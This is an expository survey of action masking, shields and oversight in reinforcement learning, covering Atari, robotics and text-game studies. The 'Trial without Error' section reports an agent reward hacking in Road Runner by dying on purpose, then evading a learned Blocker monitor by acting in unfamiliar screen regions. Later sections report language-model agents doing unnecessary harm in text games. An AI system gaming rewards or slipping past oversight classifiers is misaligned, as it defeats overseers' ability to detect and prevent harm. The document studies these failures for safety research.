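Penalties did worse on large maps in the µRTS experiment, but the reason was not fully clear. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) identify one cause in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. For example, an agent may be in a corridor that leads to a staircase. "Descend" is invalid everywhere in the corridor, so training makes it less likely there. Because the network uses the same parameters for every state and the staircase looks partly like the corridor, training also makes "descend" less likely at the staircase, before the agent has ever reached it.

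Their proof covers policies in which each logit is a weighted sum of features of the state. It assumes that all actions start out equally likely, and it has two further conditions. In every state the agent has visited, the action must be invalid and strictly worse than the best valid action. The features of the unvisited state s\* must also overlap with those of the visited states, weighted by how strongly training pushes the action down in each. Every training step then lowers the action's logit at s\*. If K is the total reduction and n is the number of actions,

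$$\pi(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

The bound holds because the changes to the logits add up to zero, so when the logit of "descend" falls by K, the other logits rise by K in total. If all n logits start at zero, the denominator of the softmax starts at n, and it can't fall below n because the exponential function is convex. The numerator for "descend" is e^(−K), so the probability of "descend" is at most e^(−K)/n.

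With 43 actions, "descend" starts with a probability of 1/43, or 2.3%. That probability is at most 0.31% when K reaches 2 and below 0.01% when K reaches 5.5. At that point, an agent standing on the staircase would need more than 10,000 tries on average to go down.

This can happen without any penalty, because an action that does nothing is still worse than one that makes progress. A penalty makes the invalid action look worse still and so strengthens the push against it. Developers often counteract such collapses with an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random. The bonus does put a floor under the probability, but the guaranteed floor can be extremely low. It is

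$$\exp\left(-\frac{r_{max}}{\beta(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

where r_max is the largest reward and β the size of the bonus. With a largest reward of 1, a β of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, this comes to e^(−10,000). A bigger bonus raises the floor but also makes the agent act more randomly everywhere else.

### What happened in Craftax and MiniHack

Zabounidis and colleagues tested the prediction in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, where an invalid action does nothing and earns nothing. Without a mask, the probability of "descend" in states where it was valid fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames. In a MiniHack task with 11 actions, where the agent must get through a series of rooms and corridors, the probability of opening an adjacent door fell from 9% to below 0.1%. With a mask, both probabilities stayed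 at roughly 50% to 100%.

The unmasked agents recovered once they had reached enough staircases and doors by chance. By the end of training, the best unmasked agent in Craftax scored 43.9, close to its masked counterpart's 45.6. The delay was more noticeable than the gap in final scores. In the MiniHack task, unmasked agents needed 84% of the training frames to reach the full score, while masked agents of the same design needed 63%.

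A mask protects rare actions, but the agent then has no reason to learn when they are valid. When the researchers removed the mask, the score in Craftax fell to −0.9, about what an agent would get for losing nine health points and achieving nothing. In MiniHack, the score fell from 0.9–1.0 to 0.1–0.3. Both drops were much worse than the one in µRTS.

Their solution is to add outputs to the network that learn to predict which actions are valid while the agent trains under the true mask. Training gives more weight to mistakes about actions the policy is likely to choose. After training, the predictions replace the true mask. The table shows Craftax scores for three network designs.

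| Network | Never masked | True mask only | Mask prediction, tested with true mask | Mask prediction, tested with learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| With memory | 36.7 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

Replacing the true mask with the learned one lowers the hybrid agent's score from 48.8 to 43.2, a loss of about 11%. Zabounidis and colleagues report a loss of 2% because they compare 43.2 with the 43.9 of an agent that never had a mask. The simple network lost almost nothing with the learned mask. The loss depends heavily on which mistakes the learned mask makes. When the researchers trained the hybrid network's predictions without the extra weighting, its score with the learned mask was only 21.2.

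People can inspect a learned mask and correct its errors. But training it requires the true mask, so it suits cases where a simulator can provide the true mask during training but nobody can provide it afterwards.

Agents that schedule factory work also depend on a mask. In *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) train agents to assign jobs to machines that may break down. They use an ordinary mask for breakdowns, which the agent could not infer from the factory's standing rules. For the standing rules, they also try pushing down the logits of invalid actions so that the network learns the rules. This could reduce the need for a mask later, but it may bring back some of the suppression that Zabounidis and colleagues describe.

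### Masks that encode expert opinion

The masks in µRTS and Craftax encoded facts about each game. In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) used masks to impose expert advice on business decisions. They expected managers to trust an agent more if it followed familiar rules, but their experiments measured only performance.

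Some advice is provably optimal, meaning that at least one best plan starts with the recommended action, so enforcing it cannot lower the best attainable return. Because a rule of thumb has no such proof, Stappert and colleagues usually let the agent also choose actions near the one the rule recommended.

The first task was a car paint shop. Cars arrive in random colours and wait in lanes, and the agent tries to send them on to be painted with as few colour changes as possible. Two of the rules were provably optimal. If the next car out of a lane has the colour in use, the agent must take it. If an arriving car has the colour in use and a lane is empty, the agent must send the car through that lane. A third rule, to store a car behind one of the same colour, was only a rule of thumb. The agent had to follow it only when neither proven rule applied. A basic mask also removed impossible moves.

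Agents generally did better the more masks they had. With eight lanes of eight places, the agent with all the masks made about half as many colour changes as the agent with none, but there was almost no difference with two lanes of two places.

In the second task, the agent had to keep a company's electricity use below a limit all day. It could switch off the air conditioning for 15 minutes at a time, but only three times a day, and it learned whether it had succeeded only at the end of the day. An untrained agent that switches the air conditioning off half the time uses up its three chances in about 90 minutes. Stappert and colleagues let the agent switch it off only when forecast consumption was above a threshold.

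Within the million training steps allowed, the agent never succeeded without this mask, or with a threshold of 0.6 or lower. With a threshold of 1.2, just below the limit of 1.24, it succeeded every day when the forecasts were perfect and on 34% of days when they were noisiest. The rule is only a rule of thumb when forecasts are noisy. If the forecast is 1.15 and actual consumption would be 1.30, the mask makes a false block, and the company exceeds its limit.

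The third task was to reorder stock. Storing an item cost 1 per period, and a lost sale cost either 1 or 4. A well-known rule of thumb is to order enough to bring the stock, including orders on the way, up to a fixed level. One mask kept the agent's order within 10 items of the amount given by this rule, and another prevented it from ordering less than that amount.

When a lost sale cost 4 and delivery times varied, the masks reduced the average cost from 8.31 to 7.93 and 8.11. When a lost sale cost only 1, they raised it from 3.27 to 3.56 and 3.79 (9% and 16%). The rule approaches the best policy as lost sales become very expensive. When lost sales are cheap, running out of stock occasionally can be better, and the masks made this harder for the agent to learn.

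Stappert and colleagues could see the harm because they also trained an agent without a mask. A company that trained only the masked agent would get an ordering policy close to its usual practice and would have little reason to suspect that a cheaper one existed. It could check fairly simply by running an unmasked agent in a simulator.

### Removing moves the agent has already tried

A mask can also make an agent search more widely. In *VAM* (Verbalized Action Masking), Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use temporary masks to stop a language model from repeating the same answer. Each mask is a list of allowed moves in the model's instructions. They tested the method on chess.

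The underlying training method samples a group of eight answers to the same question and scores each relative to the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

Here r_i is the reward for answer i. If all eight answers name the same move, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about which move is better.

VAM starts with all the allowed moves in a position and samples eight answers from the model. The chess engine Stockfish rates each move by the probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw. If Stockfish's top-rated move is among the eight answers, the search stops. Otherwise, VAM removes the moves the model just tried from the allowed set and samples eight more answers, for up to four rounds. The model then trains on the answers from every round.

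Suppose the model chooses one move 60% of the time, another 30%, and the best move only 1%. The chance that the best move appears in eight answers is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. If VAM removes the two most likely moves and the remaining moves keep their relative probabilities, the best move's share rises to 10%, and the chance that it appears in the next eight answers rises to 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.

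The model can still name a move outside the list, so the mask isn't a hard filter. If the model does this, it receives a penalty and the attempt ends. The removal of a move also doesn't imply that the move is bad.

With the same number of sampled answers, models trained with VAM solved more chess puzzles than models trained without it. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with VAM outperformed a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. Zhang and colleagues also trained some models on a fixed set of 100,000 positions and others on positions from games against Stockfish. The first group solved more puzzles, while the second made better moves on average over a full game.

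Both kinds of training relied on Stockfish's ratings. The temporary masks help the model find moves it would rarely have tried, but a good move that Stockfish underrates would still earn a low reward.

### Learning an unknown mask

Sometimes nobody can supply the mask. In civil engineering, for example, an action might refine a building's design, and checking whether the new design meets the requirements may take extensive simulation. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, study how much reward an agent must give up to learn such a mask by trial and error.

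In this model, each action in each state has d known features, and a weighted sum of these features determines whether the action is valid. The agent knows the features but not the weights. Trying an action reveals its exact sum, and an invalid action ends the episode with no further reward. Each sum the agent couldn't already calculate gives it another equation for the d unknown weights. It therefore makes at most d mistakes if it never tries an action it could already have known was invalid.

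An episode has H steps worth at most 1 point each, so a mistake costs at most H. Over T episodes, an algorithm that assumes untested actions are valid until the evidence rules this out therefore loses at most H × min{T, d}. Reboul and colleagues also prove that, on some problems, every algorithm must lose at least

$$\frac{H}{4}\min\{T,\, d-1\}$$

With 10 steps, 16 features and 100 episodes, the worst-case loss for the best algorithm lies between 37.5 and 160 points. The hard cases resemble a room where only one door leads anywhere and trying one door gives no information about the others, so an agent can only try doors at random.

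These results suggest another reason why penalties are a poor way to learn a mask. An action's validity is fixed, so a single attempt can establish it. A penalty mixes this information into a reward that may vary randomly, so a standard algorithm averages it over many attempts, as it would any noisy reward.

An agent can often reduce its losses by choosing when to make its mistakes. Suppose some doors lead to a side corridor that gives a point per step, and the same choice of doors appears again at the end. A wrong choice at the start can lose the points for the whole episode, but a wrong choice at the end loses only the last point. The optimistic algorithm never uses the corridor to delay its tests, because it always estimates a slightly higher return from trying the next untested door at the start.

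Reboul and colleagues propose an algorithm that plans its tests. It adds an artificial reward for reaching an untested action, just large enough to make exploring worth as much as the most optimistic estimate of the best policy. This favours tests that the agent can reach after collecting ordinary rewards. In their comparison on 1,000 random problems, the two algorithms did about equally well when starting from scratch. When the agents already had the mask from a similar task, the planning algorithm lost less reward on all but the smallest problems.

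## A human who blocks catastrophic moves in Atari games

A shield needs a written rule, and most action masks need a list of allowed actions. But people can often recognise a disastrous move even if they couldn't write a rule that covers every case. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used this ability to filter an agent's actions. A person watched the agent learn Atari games and blocked every action that was about to cause a catastrophe. After about four hours, a program trained to imitate the person's decisions took over.

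An action counts as catastrophic here if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a self-driving car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian. Trial and error alone cannot meet this standard, because an agent without prior knowledge learns that an action is catastrophic only by trying it or something similar.

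### Handing over to a classifier

Two of the researchers acted as overseers, with the game slowed down so they could check every frame. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer sent a safe one to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty. Each situation and proposed action went into a dataset, labelled by whether the overseer had blocked the action.

The researchers then trained an image classifier, which they call the Blocker, to predict these labels. It scores each proposed action and blocks any that score above a threshold. A low threshold blocks many safe actions but misses few catastrophic ones. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the game. Once the Blocker did well on examples it had not trained on, the person left and the game returned to full speed for another 12 to 24 hours of training.

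Nobody normally minds if an Atari agent dies, so the researchers had to choose what would count as a catastrophe.

| Game | Catastrophe | What the Blocker did | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | Moved the paddle up instead | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Carried out the action without firing | No catastrophes |
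| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Made the agent choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

An overseer could prevent any of these at the last moment without being good at the game. Preventing the agent from losing a point in Pong would have been much harder, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier. A formally computed shield can account for consequences further ahead, but it requires a model of the game.

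Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, they died at a rate of 0.005 per frame. The Blocker cut this rate by a factor of 50, to one death per 10,000 frames. That still adds up to 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames, which would be far too many if the deaths were real.

The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game.

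### Why the penalised agent kept relapsing

Saunders and colleagues compared the blocked agents with agents that a person blocked only at first. After that, these agents were free to make catastrophic moves but lost points for them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best total return the agents achieved, so a catastrophe could never bring a net gain. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or −1, which ruled out such a large penalty and made the comparison weaker.

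The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped causing them completely. They also learned more slowly and scored lower than the blocked agents.

One possible explanation is chance, since the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution and will occasionally pick a bad one. Another is forgetting. To separate the two, the researchers counted how many catastrophes a blocked Pong agent attempted per episode, then switched off its randomness, its learning or both.

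| How the agent chose actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness made the agent worse while it was still learning. Stopping learning cut the attempts at catastrophic actions by three quarters, and doing both eliminated them. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. This strongly suggests that further training was overwriting what the agent had learned about the danger.

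Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had already described how this happens. A neural network generalises from its training data. Once an agent avoids a danger, examples of that danger become rare in the data or drop out of the agent's memory, and nothing stops the policy from drifting back towards it. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the agent forgets that too. Penalties for invalid actions have almost the opposite problem, since they can suppress an action even in states where the agent needs it.

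Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F that a state will soon lead to catastrophe. It has its own store of dangerous states and never discards them. Training then lowers the estimated value of an action that leads to state s′:

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s')$$

Here r is the immediate reward, Q the estimated value of the best next action and λ the strength of the fear. In the game Asteroids, agents with a fear model scored higher and had fewer catastrophes. But the agent can still enter dangerous states, and the fear model needs some catastrophes to learn from.

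Lipton and colleagues also prove that an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in dangerous states. With λ at 0.5, that limit is 0.005 per step when ε is 1%, but 0.2 when ε is 40%. The guarantee therefore offers little protection when a good policy is often in dangerous states.

The blocked agent in Pong also forgot what it had learned, but when it tried the forbidden move, the Blocker stopped it. The agent could then relearn from the penalty without causing another catastrophe.

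### An exploit the Blocker did not recognise

Agents playing Road Runner are known to raise their score by dying. The player is a bird that earns points for eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote chasing it. Dying at the right moment on Level 1 sends the bird back to repeat part of the level, where it can earn more than it would on the harder Level 2. Blocking every death on Level 1 should therefore also prevent this reward hacking.

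The first version of the Blocker stopped the usual form of the exploit, and deaths stayed rare, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the bird running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The scene looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, which is probably why the Blocker did not detect the danger.

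The researchers checked the 20,000 frames in the training set, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as searching at random for inputs that fool the Blocker, a classifier it did not need to understand. Once the familiar exploit no longer worked, the versions that still earned points were those that looked unlike anything the overseer had labelled. This kind of filter can therefore push reward hacking towards unfamiliar behaviour.

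The unfamiliar behaviour was easy to notice in this case because deaths had been rare and then rose suddenly. The death rate had jumped a few times before, but the score fell each time, which suggested ordinary failures. This time the agent was dying to earn more points, and someone looking only at the score could have mistaken that for progress.

The researchers could see the problem because the game counts deaths independently of the Blocker. If they had relied on the Blocker alone to recognise catastrophes, they would not have recorded the ones it missed.

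### A good tactic that the rule forbade

In Space Invaders, the player shoots at descending aliens from behind barriers. A player can shoot a narrow slit through a barrier and attack through it, but the ban on hitting the barriers rules out this tactic.

Saunders and colleagues found that the ban did not harm performance, but the unrestricted agent did not appear to use the tactic either. The experiment therefore shows only that the ban did not hurt this agent at its level of skill. An agent that explores better might discover the slit and benefit from it, and the same ban would then reduce its performance.

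The ban also affected moves it allowed. After the overseer blocked the agent's shots at the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier, where it did not risk a penalty. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples under those two would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

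### Counting blocked attempts

As with the shielded water tank, an agent that keeps trying forbidden moves can get the same score as one that never does. Counting the blocked attempts gives an estimate of how dangerous the agent would be without the Blocker. The blocked Pong agent attempted roughly one catastrophe every hundred games, so it would cause catastrophes at about that rate if nothing blocked it.

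A log of blocked attempts also shows how their number changes over time. An increase can mean that the agent is forgetting what it learned, or that it has found a source of reward that the filter blocks. Someone can then study the attempts and decide whether the block was a mistake.

However, the log omits whatever the Blocker fails to recognise, such as the deaths in the corner of the screen. It can also lack evidence of false blocks, because the penalty teaches the agent to stop trying the blocked action. If an agent in Space Invaders no longer shoots at its barriers, the log does not show whether the slit was useless or the penalty deterred the agent before it could learn whether the slit helped.

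### How much human time the method needs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time, C, as

$$C = t_{human} \times \rho \times N_{cat}$$

where t_human is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. For Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120:

$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 = 15{,}936 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

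Oversight was this cheap because a beginner makes the same mistake constantly. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the overseer had started with an agent this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

$$0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9{,}600{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 111 \text{ days}$$

of watching around the clock, or 333 eight-hour shifts. Competent agents are the expensive ones to supervise in this way, even when the rule is as simple as keeping a paddle away from the bottom of the screen.

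Catastrophes that occur late in a game also require a lot of human oversight. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can die by walking off a ledge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. The researchers estimate that overseeing those frames would take a person at least a year.

They suggest agents that seek out catastrophes early, which lowers ρ. Another option is to call the person only when the agent approaches danger or enters an unfamiliar area. But the program that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, so it faces much the same problem as the Blocker.

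### People who take over from robots

Human oversight is easier with robots in one respect, because recent methods learn a task in minutes or hours instead of millions of frames. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that lets an operator take control of a robot arm with a 3D mouse whenever the arm gets stuck or heads for trouble. The system starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations and stores the operator's corrections with them. It learns equally from this collection and from the robot's own experience. A classifier gives a reward when the task is complete.

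The robots reached 100% success on every task, including inserting computer memory and assembling a car dashboard. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took six. Robots trained by imitation, in most cases with the same amount of human data, averaged 49.7%. Corrections were essential for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, HIL-SERL's success rate was 48% for inserting memory and 0% for assembling the dashboard.

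During a takeover, the operator completely blocks the robot's own action. The reward determines what the robot keeps from the correction, so it could improve on the operators' methods rather than just copy them. HIL-SERL needed 5.4 seconds per task on average, compared with 9.6 for imitation, and learned to release and regrasp a badly held USB connector. The operators intervened less and less, and by the end of training the robots worked alone. Luo and colleagues recommend specific corrections and advise against repeated long takeovers that finish the task, because these make the robot overestimate how well it will do.

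*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) uses no reward. Its method assigns a positive value to the person's actions during a takeover and a negative value to the action the person interrupted. Two mobile robots learned within 15 minutes, with about seven minutes of human supervision. One navigated a corridor with success rates of 85% to 100% on four subtasks, compared with 25% to 60% for plain imitation. The two robots followed a person successfully in 80% to 100% of trials.

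This method assumes the person is right. If someone interrupts a good but odd manoeuvre, the robot learns that it is bad, and no task reward can correct the mistake.

### Automating the takeover

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, train a network much like the Blocker, but use it to call the expert instead of replacing them. The expert watches the first two runs. The network then learns to give low scores to the expert's actions and high scores to agent actions that clearly differ from them. The agent asks for help when its planned action scores high enough.

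In simulated driving, this agent completed 82% of its journeys after about 2,000 steps of expert control. An agent that asked for help based on its own uncertainty completed 58%. The expert was a trained network with a success rate of 84%, so the experiment does not show how well the method handles inconsistent or mistaken people. The agent also asks for help when its choice differs from the expert's, even if its own choice is better, and then learns to imitate the expert.

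In robot training, most human effort goes into attempts that are harmless but get nowhere, according to Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*. Their system estimates progress V on a scale from 0 to 1 and intervenes when the robot stalls for several steps. Its measure of stalling is

$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma_r^i\,(\epsilon - \Delta V_{t-i})$$

where ΔV is the progress made in one step, ε the progress expected, K the number of recent steps considered and γ_r a discount for older steps. Suppose ε is 0.05, K is 3 and γ_r is 0.9. A robot stuck at 0.3 gets a value of 0.7 × 0.05 × 2.71, or about 0.095, while one that advances by 0.05 per step gets 0. If the value is too high, a second policy steers the robot towards a promising state from earlier training.

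On five tasks, this raised the average success rate from 81% with HIL-SERL to 88% and reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. But the progress estimate comes from past successes and failures, so a new route to the goal may look like a stall. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a poor estimate can trigger recovery too early, and that people are still needed for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures.

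Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replace the operator with a single recorded demonstration. Their system, AutoSERL, guides the robot back whenever it strays more than two centimetres from the relevant part of the recorded path. After eight minutes of training, robots inserted a USB connector in all 50 test trials and a plug in all 50. A version with 20 demonstrations but no interventions succeeded in 20 of the USB trials and none of the plug trials.

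Liu and colleagues recognise that the demonstration may not show the best way to do the task and that constant correction would suppress exploration. When the starting position is fixed, they switch off all guidance after the first successful episode with fewer than ten interventions. The robot can then leave the demonstrated path, having already learned to succeed near it.

Other recent systems still use a human operator but need less of the operator's time. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that using preferences to correct segments of behaviour raised average success from 58.0% to 82.5% and cut human control from 47.1% to 32.3% of steps. Average training time fell from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. *Res-HIL* (2026), which learns adjustments to an existing policy, exceeded 90% success on an easy peg-in-hole task within a few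 minutes, with less human control than HIL-SERL.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, go furthest in automating the operator's job. Their scheduler learns when to let the robot act alone, when to guide it towards a demonstrated path and when to run a programmed plan. They compared their system with three of the earlier systems on five tasks, including inserting a tube and folding a towel.

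| System | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

Training took between 29 and 131 minutes. In the longest run, which taught the robot to transfer a ring, a person controlled 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. But people remained available to take over in an emergency, and the figures for human control exclude the time they spent watching. The figures also exclude the work of preparing the programmed plans. When the researchers removed these plans on two tasks, success fell to zero on both.

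Automated helpers still controlled the robot for much of its training, and interventions of all kinds took up 56% of steps. A robot that succeeds with this much help may fail alone, so Lin and colleagues regularly withdraw the automated help for a short period. The robot passes this test if it completes the task or makes enough progress without straying too far from the demonstrated path. During training on the ring task, its success rate without help rose from 0% to 88%, and the scheduler increased the robot's share of control from 36% to 91%. An unusual approach can still pass if it completes the task within the test period, but one that needs longer may fail for straying too far from the path.

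## Moral filters on actions in text adventure games

Text adventure games often award points for theft, burglary or killing, so a filter that blocks these actions conflicts with maximizing the score. There is usually no such conflict when an operator corrects a robot, because the operator and the reward both favor finishing the task.

The player of a text adventure reads a description of a scene and types a command, such as "go west". The game describes the result and awards points for solving puzzles. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test called Jiminy Cricket, built from 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. Student annotators spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every place where a player can do good or harm. Trespassing has a severity of 1, theft 2 and murder 3. An agent's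 harm score is the sum of these numbers over an attempt, and it doesn't affect the points the game awards.

Points and morals often conflict in these games. In walkthroughs by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were harmful.

### Lowering the value of harmful actions

A player can type far too many different commands for an agent to try them all. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore built on an existing agent called CALM, in which a small language model proposes commands and a second network estimates the long-term value Q of each one in points. Their filter adds another language model, trained on everyday moral judgments. It receives each command as a short sentence, such as "I get lamp.", and returns a score f for how immoral the action is. If the score is above a threshold τ, the filter lowers the command's value:

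$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - \gamma \cdot \mathbf{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

Here c is the current scene, a the command, and γ the size of the deduction, which was 10. The bracketed term is 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The agent then turns the values into probabilities with a softmax.

Suppose stealing a lamp has a value of 2 and two harmless commands have a value of 1 each. Without the filter, the agent steals the lamp 58% of the time. The filter subtracts 10 from the value of stealing, which lowers the probability to about 0.006%, so the filter is almost a hard one. But if the filter flags every proposed command, all the values fall by 10 and the probabilities don't change.

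The researchers compared this filter with a penalty that deducted 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action. They also tested both methods with the annotators' labels instead of the moral model. Each agent started from five different points in every game and could enter up to 100 commands per attempt.

| Agent | Harm score | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 3.13 | 3.68% |
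| Penalty, moral model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Filter, moral model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty, annotators' labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Filter, annotators' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

With the moral model, the filter reduced harm by 39% and barely lowered completion. Hendrycks and colleagues report a 64% reduction in their text, but their table doesn't support this. The penalty was less effective, especially with the annotators' labels, where it left nearly ten times as much harm as the filter. A penalised agent can still gain overall from a theft that earns enough points. The filtered agent did less harm than the unfiltered one throughout training.

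The filter's small effect on game progress is weak evidence that moral behavior barely hinders progress, because these agents completed less than 4% of each game on average. An agent that never reaches the puzzles that require harm loses no progress by refusing to cause it. The experts' walkthroughs contain little unnecessary harm and still have an average harm score of 14.12.

### Proposing fewer harmful actions

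GALAD, an agent by Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, applies the moral judgment earlier. *Zork I* allows around 100 trillion commands at each step, so the model that proposes commands largely determines what the agent explores. GALAD's proposal model learns from transcripts of other text games. During this training, a much larger model of social norms called Delphi estimates the probability that each action in the transcripts is bad in its context. That probability determines how much the proposal model learns from the example:

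$$L = \lambda\,(1 - P(bad \mid c,a))\,L_{seq}$$

L_seq is the ordinary training loss for predicting the action, and λ is a constant. An action with a 90% probability of being bad gets a weight of 0.1, and one with a 20% probability gets 0.8. The proposal model therefore learns mostly from acceptable actions. The guidance is soft because the model can still propose a harmful command. Delphi has 11 billion parameters and would be too slow to run at every step, but the agent no longer uses it once play begins.

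Ammanabrolu and colleagues ignored severity in their harm scores, so the scores below are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Agent | Harm score | Share of game completed | Harm per 1% completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter (CALM) | 2.35 | 3.48% | 0.68 |
| Filter by Hendrycks and colleagues | 1.48 | 3.39% | 0.44 |
| Same filter, proposal model trained on more data | 2.16 | 3.62% | 0.60 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% | 0.33 |
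| GALAD with an added penalty | 1.53 | 2.45% | 0.63 |

The reported 25% reduction in harmful behaviour refers to the last column, where GALAD scores 0.33 and the next best agent 0.44. Harm itself fell by 15%. GALAD's completion was 4% higher than the next best agent's in relative terms, or 0.14 percentage points.

Adding a penalty made GALAD worse on both measures. Ammanabrolu and colleagues argue that a penalty forces the agent to pursue two conflicting goals and makes training noisier. Their penalty was much heavier than the earlier one, which may explain part of the decline.

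They also reversed the weighting to train an agent that preferred harmful actions. It completed 3.49% of each game, less than GALAD did, so preferring harmful actions gave no advantage in the small part of the games that these agents reached.

GALAD's method makes false blocks harder to find, because a command the proposal model has learned not to suggest never appears in a log of blocked attempts.

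### Stronger players do more harm

Language models now get much further in these games. In *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), models played the same 25 games for up to 500 steps without a moral filter. GPT-5 made 37.8% progress with a harm score of 17.2. With Infocom's hint booklets, it made 70.0% progress and its harm score rose to 21.8. Progress here means checkpoints passed instead of points earned, so the comparison with the older agents is rough.

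Much of the harm was probably unnecessary. Without hints, Grok 4 and o3 made almost the same progress, 31.2% and 30.9%, but their harm scores were 30.4 and 18.7. A filter on players this capable would have more harm to prevent, but it could also reduce their progress more.

### Steering an agent after training

MACHIAVELLI is a newer collection of 134 text games in which the player picks actions from a list. Its labels cover 13 kinds of ethical violation, including deception and stealing, and record attempts to gain power. *AI Deception* (2023) reports that in early tests, agents trained only on reward achieved the most goals and behaved unethically most often.

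Retraining such an agent is slow, so Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, steer it while it plays. They train a separate classifier for each kind of violation and convert its scores into probabilities that favour harmless actions. They then mix these with the probabilities of an agent trained for points:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{agent}(a) + \alpha\,P_{classifier}(a)$$

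This amounts to letting the classifier make a share α of the choices. If the agent would kill with 80% probability and the classifier gives that action 10%, an α of 0.5 results in a 45% probability. Even a classifier probability of zero would leave 40%, so the classifier makes the action less likely but does not rule it out.

The table shows averages over ten games. Points are a percentage of the maximum, and violation scores are scaled so that random play scores 100. Each steered agent avoids one kind of violation, and the row for steered agents gives their average total.

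| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 |
| Steered, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Moral filter during training | 27.7 | 106 |

At full strength, the classifier chooses every action and the agent earns no more than random play. Even at 0.2, when the classifier chooses only one action in five, the agent loses about a third of its points, perhaps because a few changed actions can disrupt a long quest. The agent in the bottom row trained with a filter much like the one in Jiminy Cricket. It had the same violation score as the agent steered at 0.2 but kept most of its points, probably because it had learned to score with the actions the filter allowed.

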